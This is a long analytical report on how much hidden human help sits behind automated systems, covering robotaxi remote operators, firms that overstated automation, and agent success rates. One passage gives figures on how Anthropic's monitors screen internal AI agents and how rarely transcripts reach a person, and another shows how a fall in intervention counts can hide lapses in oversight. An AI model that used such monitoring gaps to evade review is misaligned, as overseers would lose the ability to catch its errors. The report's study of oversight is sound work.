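After the hydraulic leak, pilots working alone took about three times as long as two-pilot crews to start the correct checklist. One captain meant to hold his altitude but lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. A first officer was so busy with checklists that the aircraft descended 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before he re-engaged the autopilot. Controllers had already cleared him to descend, but he hadn't expected the descent to start. All crews had more trouble with the generator failure. The correct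 checklist disconnects the damaged drive, which could otherwise start an engine fire, but most crews that began with only one pilot in the cockpit never used it.

*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises the wider results, in which pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload and dropped tasks when something failed. They generally rated the safety of flying alone with a failure as completely unacceptable. Crews of every size made errors, but all of them landed safely, so counting only accidents would have shown no difference between one pilot and two.

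With six runs in each group, many of the differences could be due to chance. In the generator runs, for example, only two more pairs than lone pilots used the correct checklist. The cockpit was also designed for two people, and better automation might close some of the gap. The experiment measures what a second pilot adds, but it cannot test the 157,000 figure because none of the runs had an empty cockpit.

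### Remote assistance, remote driving and disengagement

Driverless taxis have human support from a control room. In *remote assistance*, a person answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a route, while the car's software continues to steer, brake and accelerate. For example, the person might decide whether a car that has stopped behind a parked lorry can go around it. In *remote driving*, a person controls the steering and pedals over a network. A *disengagement* occurs when the automated system stops driving, either because it has failed or because a person has taken over.

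These distinctions determine which interventions get counted. A car that requests help at every junction but keeps driving itself has no disengagements. A company can truthfully claim that its staff never drive, even if they make many decisions that affect where its vehicles go. Remote assistants at the trucking firm Bot Auto have narrower powers. They do no driving, but they can switch on a truck's hazard lights or help to shut it down if a police officer asks, according to The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*.

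Two sets of rules have produced most of the public data in the United States. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes that happened while an automated system was driving or shortly after it stopped. If a remote operator prevents a crash, the company has nothing to report under that order. California's Department of Motor Vehicles collected annual disengagement reports for years from companies testing on the state's roads. These reports came closer to a count of rescues, especially when a safety driver in the car took over.

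Disengagement reports are still a poor way to compare companies. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will have fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown, even if its software is worse. A safety driver who takes over early adds to the count but may not prevent anything. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were needed for safety, although they can now replay a takeover in simulation to see what the car might have done. The reports covered testing, not commercial driverless services, and remote assistance did not count as disengagement. So as a company replaced its safety drivers with a control room, the human help its cars received could disappear from the public record.

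### Seven companies that would not give a number

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, asking each company 14 questions about its remote staff, including how often they intervened. None of the seven would say how often, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the replies.

The companies answered other questions. Tesla said its operators can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo said half of its remote assistance workers are overseas, and that those workers need a local driving licence but not an American one. It had already told a Senate hearing that it had staff in the Philippines.

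The average one-way delay between car and operator ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among companies that gave a figure. Tesla did not provide one. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 to those overseas. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250. The delay hardly matters if the car has stopped to wait for an answer, but it does if someone is driving the car remotely. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

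Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at a time, so they can give at most 70 hours of help per hour. If 3,000 cars were on the road, that would be 84 seconds per car per hour. The agents therefore could not guide every car continuously, but 84 seconds is enough for eight ten-second answers, and one wrong answer can send a car into danger. The actual amount of help must be lower, because agents who were always busy would leave cars waiting, as in the van company's control room.

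To defend their position, the companies described remote staff as advisers to a system that can perform all the driving itself. They said the system would ignore dangerous or outdated advice, and they treated the frequency of interventions as confidential business information.

The first defence depends mostly on what "driving itself" means. Software that steers but can't continue until someone tells it whether a road is closed is driving itself in one sense, but it still depends on a person. Confidentiality may be a fair reason not to publish every detail, since competitors could learn which situations a company's software can't handle. But it doesn't justify withholding the figures from regulators, or a single fleet-wide rate from the public.

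Markey's staff also read too much into the missing number. They reasonably argue that frequent help would undermine companies' claims of autonomy, but infrequent help would not prove that the software is good. A car that is completely confident a closed road is open will not request help. A company could halve its interventions by letting its cars proceed when they are less certain. The rate of interventions is useful only alongside the cars' requests, the operators' answers and what happened next.

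In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) acknowledged that remote operators are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. If he is right, a rule that punished companies simply for using them would make the cars more dangerous.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

At least one incident contradicts the companies' claim that a car would reject bad advice. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. According to Markey's staff, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote operator.

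A car can reject an operator's advice if its own sensors clearly contradict it, for example if the operator tells it to drive forward and there is a wall ahead. This protection is weakest for the questions companies employ operators to answer, because cars request help when their software is uncertain and therefore often have little basis for rejecting the answer. If the software can't determine whether a bus is loading children, it can't reliably detect that the operator is wrong about it either.

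In this case the intervention increased the risk. It may not have caused the violation by itself, since the car might have passed the bus without any advice. Markey's staff ask whether the operator had an American driving licence and whether a network delay gave the operator an out-of-date picture, but they don't have answers. One case doesn't show how often operators are wrong or how often they prevent a violation.

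People outside the company would have had difficulty identifying the cause. A witness would have seen a driverless car pass a stopped school bus and blamed the software. A programmer who believed the same might have spent weeks improving the car's ability to recognise buses, when part of the problem was what the operator saw or understood. Crash records would also omit the incident if the car hit nothing.

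### New rules since April 2026

Since Markey's letter, officials have paid more attention to driverless cars obstructing emergency services than to how often people help the cars. On 8 July NHTSA wrote to companies about "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other responders, including driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that month that the Trump administration was developing new requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for dealing with emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). In September the Department of Transportation promised further rules, including standards for how well automated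 systems drive, in a five-year strategy that creates no binding duties itself.

California went further on 30 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246, most of which takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the law regulates where remote drivers can be located and how they are licensed. Companies will also need technicians who can go to an incident, and must notify local governments when a whole system fails. The law expands reporting, but Legal 500's list of its main provisions doesn't include a count of remote interventions.

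*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill in Washington, DC, dated 9 November, that would let the city control remote operators' workload by limiting their hours and setting a ratio of operators to vehicles. A ratio is easier to check than an intervention rate, since an official can count the people in a control room. But one operator for every 40 cars could be generous if each car needs help once a day and far too few if each needs it every ten minutes. To choose a sensible ratio, the city would need the intervention rate, which the seven companies withheld.

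### What crash rates show

Suppose two fleets each have one injury crash per million miles, but cars in the first ask remote operators for help every 10 miles and cars in the second every 10,000. Over a million miles, the first fleet needs 100,000 answers and the second needs 100. The fleets are equally safe as they operate today, but the second is far more autonomous, and their crash rates would not show this difference. To expand by the same distance, the first company would need a thousand times as many answers as the second.

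Removing the person who catches mistakes would expose the robot's failure rate in the pharmacies, but it might not do the same for driverless cars. Several companies told Markey that their cars are designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't contact an operator in time. If every operator went home, the crash rate might stay the same or even fall, because many cars would soon be parked. The cars' dependence on people would show up as blocked streets and stranded passengers. If a stopped taxi blocked an ambulance, a patient could die, and the crash count would not include that death.

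Crash rates measure the safety of the whole service, including its remote staff, and a city needs them to decide whether the taxis are safer than human drivers. The comparison has to cover similar roads, weather and types of crash. Comparing fatal crash rates also requires a great deal of driving. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

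To judge how autonomous the fleet is, the city would need different figures, including the number of requests per thousand miles, broken down by the type of problem, and how often the operator's answer changed the car's planned action. It would also need to know how long cars waited for answers and how many stopped in traffic because none came. Companies could report these figures as averages without revealing individual trips. If requests per mile fell without a rise in wrong decisions or stopped cars, that would be good evidence that the software was improving.

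## Human help inside AI agents and services sold as automatic

The driverless-taxi companies admit that they employ remote staff but don't disclose how often those staff help. Other firms have told investors that no humans were helping, while hired workers did much of the job. AI agents are programs that take actions, such as running code or sending messages, to reach a goal. Their helper is more often the user, who may not think of it as help.

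### Drive-through orders typed abroad

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold restaurants a voice system that takes orders at the drive-through. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated "human order taking". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that the first version of Presto's own software needed a worker to enter every order. The software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker in the Philippines, India or elsewhere. After the worker entered the order, the software converted the confirmation back into speech. In June 2023 Presto began testing a version that could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders.

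Presto nevertheless claimed "non-intervention" rates above 95%, counting only interventions by restaurant staff. If restaurant staff step in on 5 orders out of 100 and workers abroad type in all 100, the non-intervention rate is 95%, but the machine has handled no orders alone. Presto didn't consistently reach 95% even by its own definition. In December 2023 it disclosed an average of 85% for restaurants using its own technology. Some of the earlier rates came from restaurants that used another firm's software, and Presto had not checked those rates.

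A restaurant could tell from the rate how often its own staff would have to help. But it could not use the rate to predict Presto's wage bill, which would grow with every order, or what would happen if the connection to the workers failed. Presto's executives saw the problem. One objected in January 2023 that the company was telling investors about 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work".

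Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them. The SEC imposed no civil penalty.

### The shopping app with a secret dashboard

The allegations about Nate, a shopping app, remain unproven. A user who found trainers on a retailer's website could tap once, and the app would choose the size, fill in the address and pay. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI did this without human intervention, except in unusual cases.

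The US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Nate's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". According to the indictment, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand, and from late 2021 simple bots completed some of them. Nate tracked the automation rate on an internal dashboard, but Saniger, the CEO charged, allegedly restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and described the data as a trade secret.

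He also claimed a "success" rate of 93% to 97%, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The rate could be that high without any automation, because a purchase that a contractor completes is also a success. The government further alleges that Nate prioritized investors' orders so that they would go smoothly. If so, investors who tried the app before putting in money saw the contractors' fastest service.

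MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* reported Saniger's plea in December 2025. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described his case as the first of this kind to head for trial instead of a settlement, with a status conference set for 5 November.

### Amazon's checkout-free shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out technology lets shoppers take goods and leave without queuing. Cameras and sensors track what each shopper takes, and Amazon sends a receipt. The Information, a technology news site, reported in May 2023 that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system as of mid-2022. Their jobs included labelling images to train the software and checking some transactions. Retail Insight Network quotes the reporter, Theo Wayt, as saying that there were about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in May 2022, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50.

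When the story spread widely in April 2024, Amazon (2024) denied that its checkout technology relied on "human reviewers watching from afar". It said its staff label data to improve the software and do not watch live video to produce receipts. But Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review* quotes a statement saying that staff may also check "a small minority of shopping visits" when the software can't determine with confidence what someone took.

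Both sides therefore accept that people check some purchases, but they dispute how many. Amazon's denial doesn't settle this, because someone who reviews a recorded clip an hour later is not watching live video but may still decide what the customer pays. The two accounts may also describe different periods, and the software could have improved a great deal between 2022 and 2024. If one complicated visit could need several reviews, Wayt's figure doesn't mean that people checked 70% of sales, as some retellings claimed.

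Labelling old footage may improve how the software handles later customers, but the software still produces their receipts itself. Checking an uncertain purchase affects that customer's receipt, so an error rate calculated from receipts would measure the software and the reviewers together. To separate them, Amazon would have to publish how often reviewers changed the software's answer, as well as how many visits they checked.

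### Where people help an AI agent

An agent's *run* is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final result. Suppose a software company uses an agent to fix bugs and reports the share of runs that succeed. An engineer can step in at any of six points and raise that share.

| Point of help | What the engineer does | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Gives the agent clearly described bugs and keeps the vague ones | The agent gets fewer tasks that it would fail |
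| Rewriting instructions | Restarts a failed run with a hint about where the bug is | The engineer's diagnosis counts as the agent's work |
| Interrupting | Stops the agent as it starts to edit the wrong file | A run that was failing ends in success |
| Repairing the environment | Renews an expired password or installs a missing program | The agent gets past an obstacle it couldn't remove |
| Discarding runs | Deletes a failure as a faulty set-up | The failure drops out of the total |
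| Selecting the result | Has the agent try four times and keeps the best attempt | One success replaces three failures |

The choice of tasks alone can have a large effect on an agent's success rate. An agent that fixes 80% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones succeeds 50% of the time on an even mix, but 74% of the time if nine in ten bugs are easy.

Selection can have an even larger effect. If an agent succeeds on 36% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an engineer who runs it four times and can recognise a correct fix will get one 83% of the time. The gain is smaller if the agent keeps failing on the same bugs. If it always fixes the same 36 of 100 bugs and never fixes the others, the success rate after four attempts is still 36%.

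Interruptions are the easiest kind of help to count because they happen inside the agent's own program. The engineer may instead renew the password in another window, which the agent's log doesn't record. If the engineer restarts the agent with a hint, the log can show an abandoned run and then a success with no interruptions. As with the edit to Grok's prompt, the effect of the new instructions then looks like the agent's own judgement unless someone has kept both versions.

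An engineer who gives an agent the tasks it does well is using it sensibly, and the company gets its bugs fixed. But the success rate, like the pharmacies' harm count, doesn't show how well the system would work without human help.

### One success rate, counted four ways

Suppose the company starts 100 runs. Engineers discard 20, and 60 of the other 80 succeed. An engineer steps in during 24 of the 60 successful runs and none of the 20 that finish but fail.

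| What the company counts | Successes | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished runs, with or without help | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| All runs started, with or without help | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Finished runs, counting only unaided successes | 36 | 80 | 45% |
| All runs started, counting only unaided successes | 36 | 100 | 36% |

The last figure, 36%, is a lower limit on the agent's success rate without help. Some of the 24 assisted runs might have succeeded anyway, since an engineer who interrupts an agent doesn't know whether it was about to correct itself. Some of the discarded runs might have succeeded too. If every run in both groups had succeeded without help, the agent would have had 80 successes out of 100. So even with a complete log of who helped, the agent's success rate on its own could be anywhere from 36% to 80%, and the reported 75% is near the top of that range.

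The engineers can fairly discard some runs. If a power cut ended 10 of them, leaving those out gives 36 unaided successes in 90 runs, or 40%. But the engineers need a rule for exclusions that doesn't depend on the result. Otherwise they will look for a fault in the set-up when a run fails, but seldom when it succeeds.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in September 2026 that over half of its successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. This is a share of the successes, so it can't be turned into an unaided success rate without the number of attempts. If 60 of every 100 tasks succeeded, fewer than 30 did so without help, and if 90 succeeded, fewer than 45 did. A task also counts the same whether a person answered one question or spent an hour on repairs.

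### Interruptions and automatic approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed public data on how people supervise agents. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt it during a *turn*, the stretch of work between starting and stopping.

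Experienced users were more likely both to let the agent act without approving each step and to interrupt it. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

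This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since anyone who found the agent unhelpful had probably stopped using it. And a count of interruptions leaves out the help users give when they review actions for approval. A new user who reads 40 proposed actions and rejects 3 may do more to correct the agent than an experienced one who interrupts once.

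Not every interruption is a rescue. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 by their apparent reason.

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

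Only the first group clearly includes corrections. If its share is the same among experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. In the third and fourth groups, the person takes over part of the job, and what they do next happens outside the session. Someone judging the finished program would see the person's work and Claude's combined.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its staff are getting better results with less intervention. However, Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic from manually inspecting the underlying data for the study.

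The fall among staff is measured per session and the rise among experienced users is measured per turn, so the two findings are compatible. A session of 20 turns with interruptions in 5% of them has one interruption on average. A session of 10 turns with interruptions in 9% has 0.9, so the rate per turn can nearly double while the rate per session falls. Sessions can also become shorter because people abandon a failing one and start again.

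Anthropic knows less about agents that other companies build on its models. It sees their individual actions but can't reliably link them into sessions, so it can't tell a first attempt from a fourth. Claude classified 73% of these actions as involving a person in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified a person who wasn't there. But Anthropic also says that a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where it can't observe them. If a clerk corrects an agent's invoices before they go out, the agent will look unsupervised in Anthropic's data, so the estimate could also be too low.

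### How much research Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

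Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack chat messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, and there is no standard method that would let outsiders compare laboratories. The records also have gaps, because an engineer who spends two minutes fixing a file for an agent is unlikely to mention it on Slack. The task will then look more automatic than it was.

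The definition of "leads" also allows a great deal of human help. An agent that does nine-tenths of an experiment meets it, even if a researcher supplies the tenth that makes the result usable. The scale's AL4 excludes choosing the question, because a person writes the instruction. So 26% is the share of work in which Claude did most of the task, not the share it would have finished without help.

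Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is compatible with Anthropic's index, since the tasks and the standard were different, and a model can do most of a job and still leave it unfit to use. The trial assessed the quality of the work. To measure human help as well, a tester has to log each hint, repair and restart, and also run the same tasks without that help.

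Counting the code that AI writes also leaves out human work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside the company. Suppose writing and reviewing a program once took 50 hours each, and AI cuts the writing to 5. People now write almost none of the code, but reviewing it takes 50 of the remaining 55 hours, or 91%.

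Anthropic also reported how it monitors the roughly 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time. Software checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week and sends about 50 to people. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two in every thousand transcripts, so people see roughly one in one or two million through this channel. Engineers also watch their own agents, but the count excludes those observations.

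The blocks are catches, like the pharmacist's, but some will have been false alarms, so the number of blocks is not a failure rate. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor key figures.

### What a fall in interventions can mean

A falling intervention rate, which developers naturally read as progress, could also mean that supervisors have stopped paying attention or that the agent is getting easier tasks.

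Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 20 of every 100 runs, and its supervisors interrupt 15 of those runs in time. Five mistakes remain in the 85 runs that nobody interrupted. A year later, the supervisors interrupt only six runs in 100.

| Measurement | The agent improved | Supervisors stopped looking | Tasks became easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per 100 runs | 15, then 6 | 15, then 6 | 15, then 6 |
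| Mistakes in the runs nobody interrupted | 5, then 2 | 5, then 14 | 5, then 2 |
| Unaided success on a fixed set of tasks | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The intervention count is the same in all three cases. To find out whether supervisors have become inattentive, the company can carefully re-check a random sample of the runs they left alone. To tell whether the agent has improved or the work has become easier, it needs to give the old and new versions the same tasks without human help. Those tasks have to stay out of the agent's training data, or the agent may do well because it has already seen the answers.

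The causes can also occur together, since supervisors may watch an agent less closely once it improves, as the pharmacist did with her better robot. The doubled success rate in Anthropic's internal figures is evidence that inattention isn't the whole explanation, but only if Claude judged success reliably. Claude could easily overlook the same mistakes as a supervisor.

Human help can also go uncounted when it comes before the agent starts work. With practice, an engineer learns to put everything the agent will need into the first instruction. She might then intervene three times per task instead of five, but spend an extra half-hour writing the instructions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time, among other measures, which would capture this shift. If the total human time per finished task stayed at two hours, the drop in interventions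 would mean only that the engineer was helping earlier. If the total human time fell to 20 minutes on equally difficult tasks, and re-checking found no more mistakes than before, the agent would be doing more of the work.

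## Detecting and estimating interventions that were not recorded

A company that starts logging human help today still won't know how much its AI agent received last year. To find out, it has to look for traces of that help in other records, or estimate the total from what it can see. Some methods find individual interventions, while others show only how many there were or how much difference they made.

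### Comparing records that should agree

The cheapest method is to compare several records of the same events, such as the system's log, the outcomes, the staff rota, access records showing who logged in, and telemetry (measurements a machine sends automatically). The analyst aligns their timestamps, matches entries about the same case, and lists anything that appears in one record but not another. Suppose a delivery van's telemetry shows it reversing out of a dead end at 14.06, but its software never issued a command to reverse, and an operator was connected to the van from 14.05 to 14.07. The analyst has probably found an intervention, and she can ask that operator about it.

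The records need separate origins. If a clerk copies figures from one database to another, the two will agree even when both are wrong.

Records of the same events often disagree. *Trust but verify* compared six kinds of record of complications after male circumcision at six sites in Zimbabwe over three months. Only one site's records were consistent, and they all showed zero complications. At another site, the register listed five complications and the health information database listed none. A separate review that followed cases as they happened found an average complication rate of 4.62%. At that rate, the six sites could have missed about 3,000 complications in three years.

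Direct observation can detect events that staff did not record. *Beyond Human Error*, a review of medication safety in intensive care, reports that direct observation found 0.95 errors per patient per day, while voluntary reports captured as few as 0.02. Definitions of an error vary widely between studies, which may explain part of the gap. The figures are for errors rather than rescues, but staff have even less reason to report a successful rescue.

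### Process mining

*Process mining* rebuilds the actual sequence of work from an event log, in which each entry has a case number, an activity, a time and preferably a name. The software groups the entries by case, puts them in order and draws a map of the routes the cases took. An analyst compares the map with the official procedure, or with what the automation can do. In a process that supposedly runs by itself, she would flag a step under a person's login, or an answer that took 40 seconds from software that normally takes two.

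In *Business Process Workarounds*, Outmazgin and Soffer searched two years of logs from five purchasing processes in three organisations for deliberate departures from procedure. Employees had described six kinds in interviews, and the researchers wrote detection rules for four of them. One rule looks for a long delay followed by several steps in quick succession. For example, a purchase request waited 15 days for a director's approval, and then two more steps took less than a minute. Staff had probably gone ahead with the purchase and completed the paperwork later. Another rule compares the person who performed a step with a list of those allowed to perform it. It found that one employee had given financial approval 44 times without the authority to do so. His approvals were scattered over two years, which makes it less likely that he was covering for a colleague's holiday.

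The share of purchase requests that skipped a required step ranged from 5.1% in one organisation to 75.3% in another. Some of these cases will be false alarms, because a log doesn't record intention. A change to an order after its approval looks like a workaround even if the manager agreed to it by phone.

The other two kinds leave no recognisable trace. An employee can split a large purchase into several small ones to avoid extra approvals, or create a fictitious record to get past a step that the software requires. Each entry looks normal, so process mining won't alert an analyst to these tricks, although an analyst who already suspects a particular trick can search for it.

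She also needs a standard to compare the map with. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) built a model from 1,820 hospital stays. The model could reproduce every stay, but it also allowed sequences that never occurred. It described what staff did without showing what they should have done. Automated systems have an advantage because their code defines which steps the machine can take.

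### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

*Capture–recapture* estimates how many events are missing from both of two lists. Zoologists developed it to count animals. They marked some, released them and counted how many marked ones turned up in a second catch.

Suppose operators report 120 interventions in a month. An independent audit of the same month finds 80, of which 24 are also in the operators' reports. The audit therefore found 24 of the 120 reported interventions, or 20%. If it found the same share of all interventions, its 80 are 20% of the total, so there were 400:

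estimated total = (120 × 80) ÷ 24 = 400

The two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different interventions, which leaves an estimated 224 that are on neither list. With only 24 matches, the estimate is imprecise. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives a total of 391, with a 95% range of roughly 280 to 500.

Health researchers use capture-recapture to check official records. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* applied Chapman's formula to positive laboratory results and official notifications. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* estimated how many drug-induced kidney injuries were missing from a French reporting database. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) uses the same idea to check registers of rooftop solar panels against remote sensing. It corrects for undetected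 panels instead of assuming that a roof has no panels when none are detected.

The lists have to cover the same population and period, as *Estimating the Total Number of Residential Fire-Related Incidents* notes in its comparison of fire-service and health records from New South Wales. Analysts must also match entries correctly. If mismatched clocks cause them to miss 6 of the 24 matches, the estimate rises from 400 to 533. False entries also inflate the estimate. If 20 of the audit's 80 entries were not interventions and none of those 20 matched, the correct estimate would be 300 instead of 400.

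The hardest requirement is independence, which means the audit must be equally likely to find an intervention whether or not operators reported it. The table shows how the total changes if the audit doesn't meet this requirement. In every row, the audit finds 20% of the reported interventions and 56 unreported ones.

| Share of unreported interventions the audit finds | Unreported interventions | Total |
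|---|---|---|
| 10% | 560 | 680 |
| 20%, the same as for reported ones | 280 | 400 |
| 40% | 140 | 260 |

The analyst can't tell from the two lists which row is correct. The first row is often the most likely, because operators remember dramatic rescues and auditors easily spot them. Suppose each list includes 60% of 100 dramatic rescues and 10% of 300 quiet ones. Each list will have 90 entries, with about 39 in common, and the formula will give 208 instead of 400. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct totals of 100 and 300, if the analyst knows which rescues were dramatic.

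A company can also make the second list more independent, for example by auditing a random sample of recordings without showing the auditor the operators' reports. It could have two auditors examine the same recordings, as factories have two inspectors look for the same defects. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes that use of the method. Both auditors would still miss any rescue that doesn't show up on the recordings.

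Public lists of AI incidents are poorly suited to the method. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), one major database is compiled by monitoring the media and another from public submissions, so a widely reported incident is likely to be in both. Both databases list failures, so they can't give a total for successful rescues, and no near-miss reporting system for AI is in wide use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that people seldom report controls that worked, and that its own counts can't show how often incidents happen.

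### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, a system handles real cases but nobody acts on its output, so nobody has a reason to correct it.

Suppose the Mill Street robot chooses a drug for each of 5,000 prescriptions but dispenses nothing, and the pharmacist fills them all by hand. Someone then compares the robot's choices with hers and investigates the differences. At its rate of 10 harmful mistakes per 1,000 prescriptions, the robot would make about 50, whereas in normal use the same number of prescriptions would harm at most one patient.

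The comparison depends on someone being able to establish the right answer. A difference between the robot and the pharmacist doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong, and if both make the same mistake there is no difference to investigate. Shadow running also doesn't remove the effect of help given before the system starts. If a clerk tidies the prescriptions before the robot reads them, the robot's results still include her work.

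The test of the nausea model on San Francisco patients' records was a kind of shadow running, because no doctor saw the predictions. But patients still received their usual anti-nausea drugs, so even this test didn't show what would have happened without the drugs.

### Withholding help at random

A more direct way to measure human help is to withhold it from some cases at random. Suppose the company that sells the expenses app lets its software read 1,000 randomly chosen receipts under £10 without clerks' help, and has someone check the totals a week later. If 100 are wrong, the software fails on about 10% of small receipts, give or take two percentage points. If customers normally see a wrong total on 1% of such receipts, clerks must be catching about 90% of the mistakes.

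The company can calculate this even if clerks never logged their corrections. But it has to control how receipts reach the clerks, or a helpful clerk may fix the ones that were supposed to be processed without human correction. The result also doesn't cover large receipts.

Hospitals can rarely withhold treatment, but they may be able to withhold a model's risk score from some patients' doctors. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss this approach in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Doctors treat these patients, called the *hold-out set*, using their own judgement. The hospital then retrains the model only on data from the hold-out set, so the model's earlier predictions don't distort the new ones. Chislett and colleagues consider hold-out sets necessary in general, partly because most British healthcare settings lack the digital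 systems to record which treatments a score prompted.

The hold-out set shows patients' risk under ordinary care without the model, not their risk without treatment. Even that estimate may be slightly inaccurate, because a doctor who sees scores for other patients may learn which kinds of patient score highly and treat the hold-out patients accordingly.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how many patients to hold out, and demonstrate their method on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A larger set produces a better model but denies the current one to more people. A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose a hospital expects 100,000 patients before the next update. Being held out adds 1 in 100 to a patient's chance of harm. A model retrained on *n* patients adds 1 in *n* to the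 chance of harm for each of the others, because it is imperfect. The expected number of extra harms is

0.01*n* + (100,000 − *n*) ÷ *n*

Holding out either 1,000 or 10,000 patients leads to about 109 extra harms. Holding out 3,200 leads to about 62, which is close to the minimum.

About 32 of those 62 harms would fall on the held-out patients, for the benefit of everyone else. Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose these patients:

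- Choosing individuals at random without asking them gives the most representative data, but their doctors lose information that could have helped.
- Choosing whole hospitals or areas lets each doctor treat all patients the same way, but makes care depend on where someone lives.
- Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the new model may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer.

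They argue that even consent may not justify withholding a score when doing so could directly harm patients. By that standard, the extra risk of 1 in 100 in the example would probably rule out a hold-out set. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a van drifting into the next lane, where no company should withhold an operator's help to collect data.

Experiments can split cases unequally. Feng and colleagues simulated a trial in which patients had a higher chance of treatment if the model recommended it. An analyst who knows each patient's chance of treatment can correct for these differences by weighting the results.

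### Simulated replay

If withholding help would be dangerous, engineers can let people intervene and simulate what would have happened otherwise. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for Waymo cars that drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. For each takeover, they followed these steps:

1. Start a simulation with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor readings just before the operator took over.
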